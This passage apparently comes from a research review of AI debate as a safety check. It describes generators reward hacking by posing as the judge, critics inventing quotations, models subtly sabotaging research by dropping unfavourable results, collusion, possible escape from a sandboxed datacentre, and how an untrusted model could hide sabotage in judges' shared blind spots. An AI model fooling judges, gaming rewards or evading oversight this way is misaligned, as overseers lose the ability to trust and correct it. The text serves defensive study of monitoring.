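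Debate also kept the generator from learning to insert comments in its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had written them. Without a critic, it did this about 90% of the time 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. With debate, it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents, so a developer can't assume it prevents the dangerous ones.

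Except in the runs where Kenton and colleagues instructed models to mislead, the models in both experiments had no reason to cause harm, so the experiments don't show how much deliberate sabotage debate would stop.

### Subtle errors and written records

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate could catch subtle errors in research, but this is still untested. They suggest that a critic might point out a hidden assumption about cause and effect, or another factor that could explain an experiment's result.

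UK AISI's plan is for a model to do alignment research and write it up as a paper. Debaters then argue over questions about the finished paper, such as whether it contains untrue claims. UK AISI acknowledges that a subtly misleading paper might pass. For example, a model could test a safety technique 20 times and report only the one test in which the technique worked, and every sentence in the paper could still be true. UK AISI would therefore also hold debates about the model's individual actions, so that a critic could object when the model drops the other 19 results.

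This might still miss a series of choices that each look reasonable but together lead the research astray. To prevent this, UK AISI is looking for an "unexploitable search" method, which would make a model choose among acceptable solutions in a suitably random way, so that it can't pick the one that serves a hidden aim. The team also thinks it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about the most harmful errors, in which case the errors they miss would mostly be minor, but a model intent on sabotage would look for harmful errors that people do miss.

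Debates also leave a record that people can inspect later. Elasky and colleagues found faulty tests in a programming benchmark through debate transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues learned how their generator was fooling the judge partly by reading what it wrote. A developer that discovered a new kind of sabotage could search old debates for warnings it had missed. These examples show that records help researchers find faults in their experiments, but not that they prevent harm. Records can also mislead, since some critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments invented quotations.

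### How long would the useful period last?

Debate can focus on subtle sabotage only if other safeguards stop cruder attacks. In UK AISI's plan, the model does its research in an offline datacentre, which is reset after each run, and sends back a paper. A commenter on the plan expected the models to get around this, perhaps by persuading people to let them out. The commenter also doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain difficult truths to the judge, and thought they were more likely to compete to manipulate it.

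The reply to this commenter came from the UK AISI researcher who expects debate to catch subtler sabotage while control measures handle such threats. The researcher called the doubts sensible but was "maybe more optimistic" that there would be such a period. The researcher was also unsure whether debaters would become honest, but thought recursive debate would help because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency rather than hide it among many claims.

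The commenter's underlying objection is that there may be little time between AI capable enough to help and radically superhuman AI, which would leave debate hardly any time to be useful. The commenter thinks they disagree with UK AISI partly because they have other kinds of AI in mind, while UK AISI is thinking about language models.

For language models, the objection is weaker than it was, because they already do useful research without being radically superhuman. It is unclear how long this period will last. Mills's sources describe unreleased models that have been difficult to contain in internal tests, so for some models it could end before debate is ready. If developers need 18 months to make debate reliable, they can use it for six months if control measures hold for two years, but not at all if the measures hold for only one.

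Another commenter expected debate to yield useful research before AI becomes capable enough to break it, but advised UK AISI to decide in advance what to ask. Once debate can support alignment research, it can also support research on making AI more capable, which would shorten the useful period.

### When do imperfect checks work well together?

A developer would probably use debate alongside other checks. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If they fail independently, the second catches 90% of what the first misses, so only 1% of all harmful outputs get past both.

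Now suppose that the checks share a blind spot that covers 50 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. Each check still misses 100 in total, so it also misses 50 of the other 950. If these other misses are independent, both checks miss about 2.6 of the same outputs (50 × 50 / 950). About 53 harmful outputs (5.3%) now get past both checks, more than five times as many as before, although neither check has become less accurate.

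Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the checks' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

In the example with the blind spot, ρ is about 0.47.

#### Models from the same family

Models from the same family, such as a large and a small version from one company, tend to make similar mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping data. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on claims known to be true or false, using both the models' answers and simple classifiers that read their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

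The table applies these correlations to two checks that each miss 10% of harmful outputs.

| Pair of checks | Correlation | Harmful outputs that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Different families, Gorbett and colleagues | 0.26 | 33 |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 41 |
| Same family, Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 42 |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 58 |

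Choosing a judge from another family helps, but choosing a more accurate judge may help more. At a correlation of 0.36, replacing one check with another that misses only 5% would cut the number that get through from 42 to about 29. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, both members of a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

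Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 examples. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these examples too, so the figures may overstate the problem for questions with a definite answer.

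A different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another type of automated judge. This overlap in errors may also grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase.

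#### Critics and judges in a debate

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models in every role, including debater and judge, and Elasky and colleagues chose each judge from the same model family as its critic. The critics in the second study mostly erred by approving bad answers, and the judges tended to repeat those errors. A developer therefore shouldn't count the critic and the judge as two independent checks.

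A reader of the June update suggested that a judge might understand a critic from its own model family better but miss the same errors the critic misses. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely to matter and planned to test critics from other families.

The 5.3% figure assumes that harmful outputs fall into the blind spot only by chance. An untrusted model that knew about the blind spot could put all its sabotage there, and both checks would miss every case.

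#### Evidence that fails for different reasons

Combining checks adds safety when whatever defeats one doesn't also defeat the others. A persuasive argument for a made-up experimental result may fool a judge and a panel of similar judges, but staff who repeat the experiment won't get that result.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. The paper considers seven techniques and seven conditions that could defeat them. Dung and Mai think debate would combine well with representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Of the two, collusion between models threatens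 only debate, while a model that pretends to share its developer's aims threatens representation engineering but, in their view, not debate. Both could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The case for this combination is weaker if debate's guarantees fail, because Dung and Mai rely on those guarantees when they say that debate can expose a deceptive model. Debate and methods for looking inside models may also be less independent than they seem, because Buhl and colleagues expect to need such methods to show that a model isn't holding back in debates. If the methods are unreliable, the arguments from debate and from the model's internals could fail together, even if a safety case presents them as separate evidence.

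### Is full debate better than one critique?

If debate's guarantees fail, the case for using it depends on whether its results justify the extra work. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the four speeches added by a full debate hardly ever changed the verdict, so a single critique is the better default for checking individual answers.

Replies may still be worth including when the judge is weak or the critic bluffs, because they let a model defend correct work. But they also give a dishonest model another chance to persuade the judge. Elasky and colleagues' cooperative debates don't show which effect would be larger if the model were trying to cause harm.

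A developer could ask for replies only when the critic objects. If the critic objected to 260 of 1,000 outputs, this would take 1,040 extra speeches instead of 4,000. Limiting replies this way would not protect against a critic that deliberately approved sabotage, so the developer might use some of the resources saved to get a second critique from another source, or to have people review a random sample of approved outputs.

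### False confidence

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that, on hard-to-verify questions, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. A judge could then grow more confident as its verdicts got worse.

Agreement between models can also mislead. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Judges underrate stronger models, so a modest score for a strong debater doesn't rule out shared errors.

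A developer can detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of their shared errors. It can't expose an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training a model to be consistent could therefore improve its results on the test without making it more truthful.

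### Could a partial safeguard increase the risk?

A safeguard that makes a model safer to use can still increase the overall risk if it leads a developer to use a model they would otherwise have withheld. Suppose using a model carries a 0.5% chance of a serious accident, and debate cuts this to 0.2%. Debate lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points if the developer would have used the model anyway, but raises it by 0.2 points if the developer would have withheld it.

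Let w be the probability that the developer would have withheld the model without debate but uses it with debate. Otherwise, assume that the developer uses it either way. The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

0.2w − 0.3(1 − w).

Debate therefore increases the overall risk if w is above 60%, the same percentage by which it cuts the risk of using the model. This applies to any safeguard, so one that cuts the risk by 10% increases the overall risk if it changes more than one decision in ten from withholding the model to using it. The calculation leaves out the benefits of using the model, such as safety research it might do, and any risk from withholding it while less careful competitors go ahead.

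The same objection applies to safety measures in other fields. Some drivers may take more risks when they wear seat belts, but seat belts still save many lives. A company under commercial pressure might also use its model regardless of progress in debate research, in which case w is low. But road accidents provide plenty of data for correcting mistaken beliefs about seat belts, whereas a developer might learn that debate misses a certain kind of sabotage only after the sabotage succeeds. Researchers also tend to work on the failures they understand, so their progress could reduce the perceived risk more than the actual risk.

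A developer could limit this danger by assuming that debate has no effect when deciding whether to use a model, and then running the debates anyway. It would relax this assumption only after tests against models trying to cause harm showed how much sabotage debate catches. Until then, debate could make the models already in use safer, but the developer would not use any capability that it would have withheld without debate.
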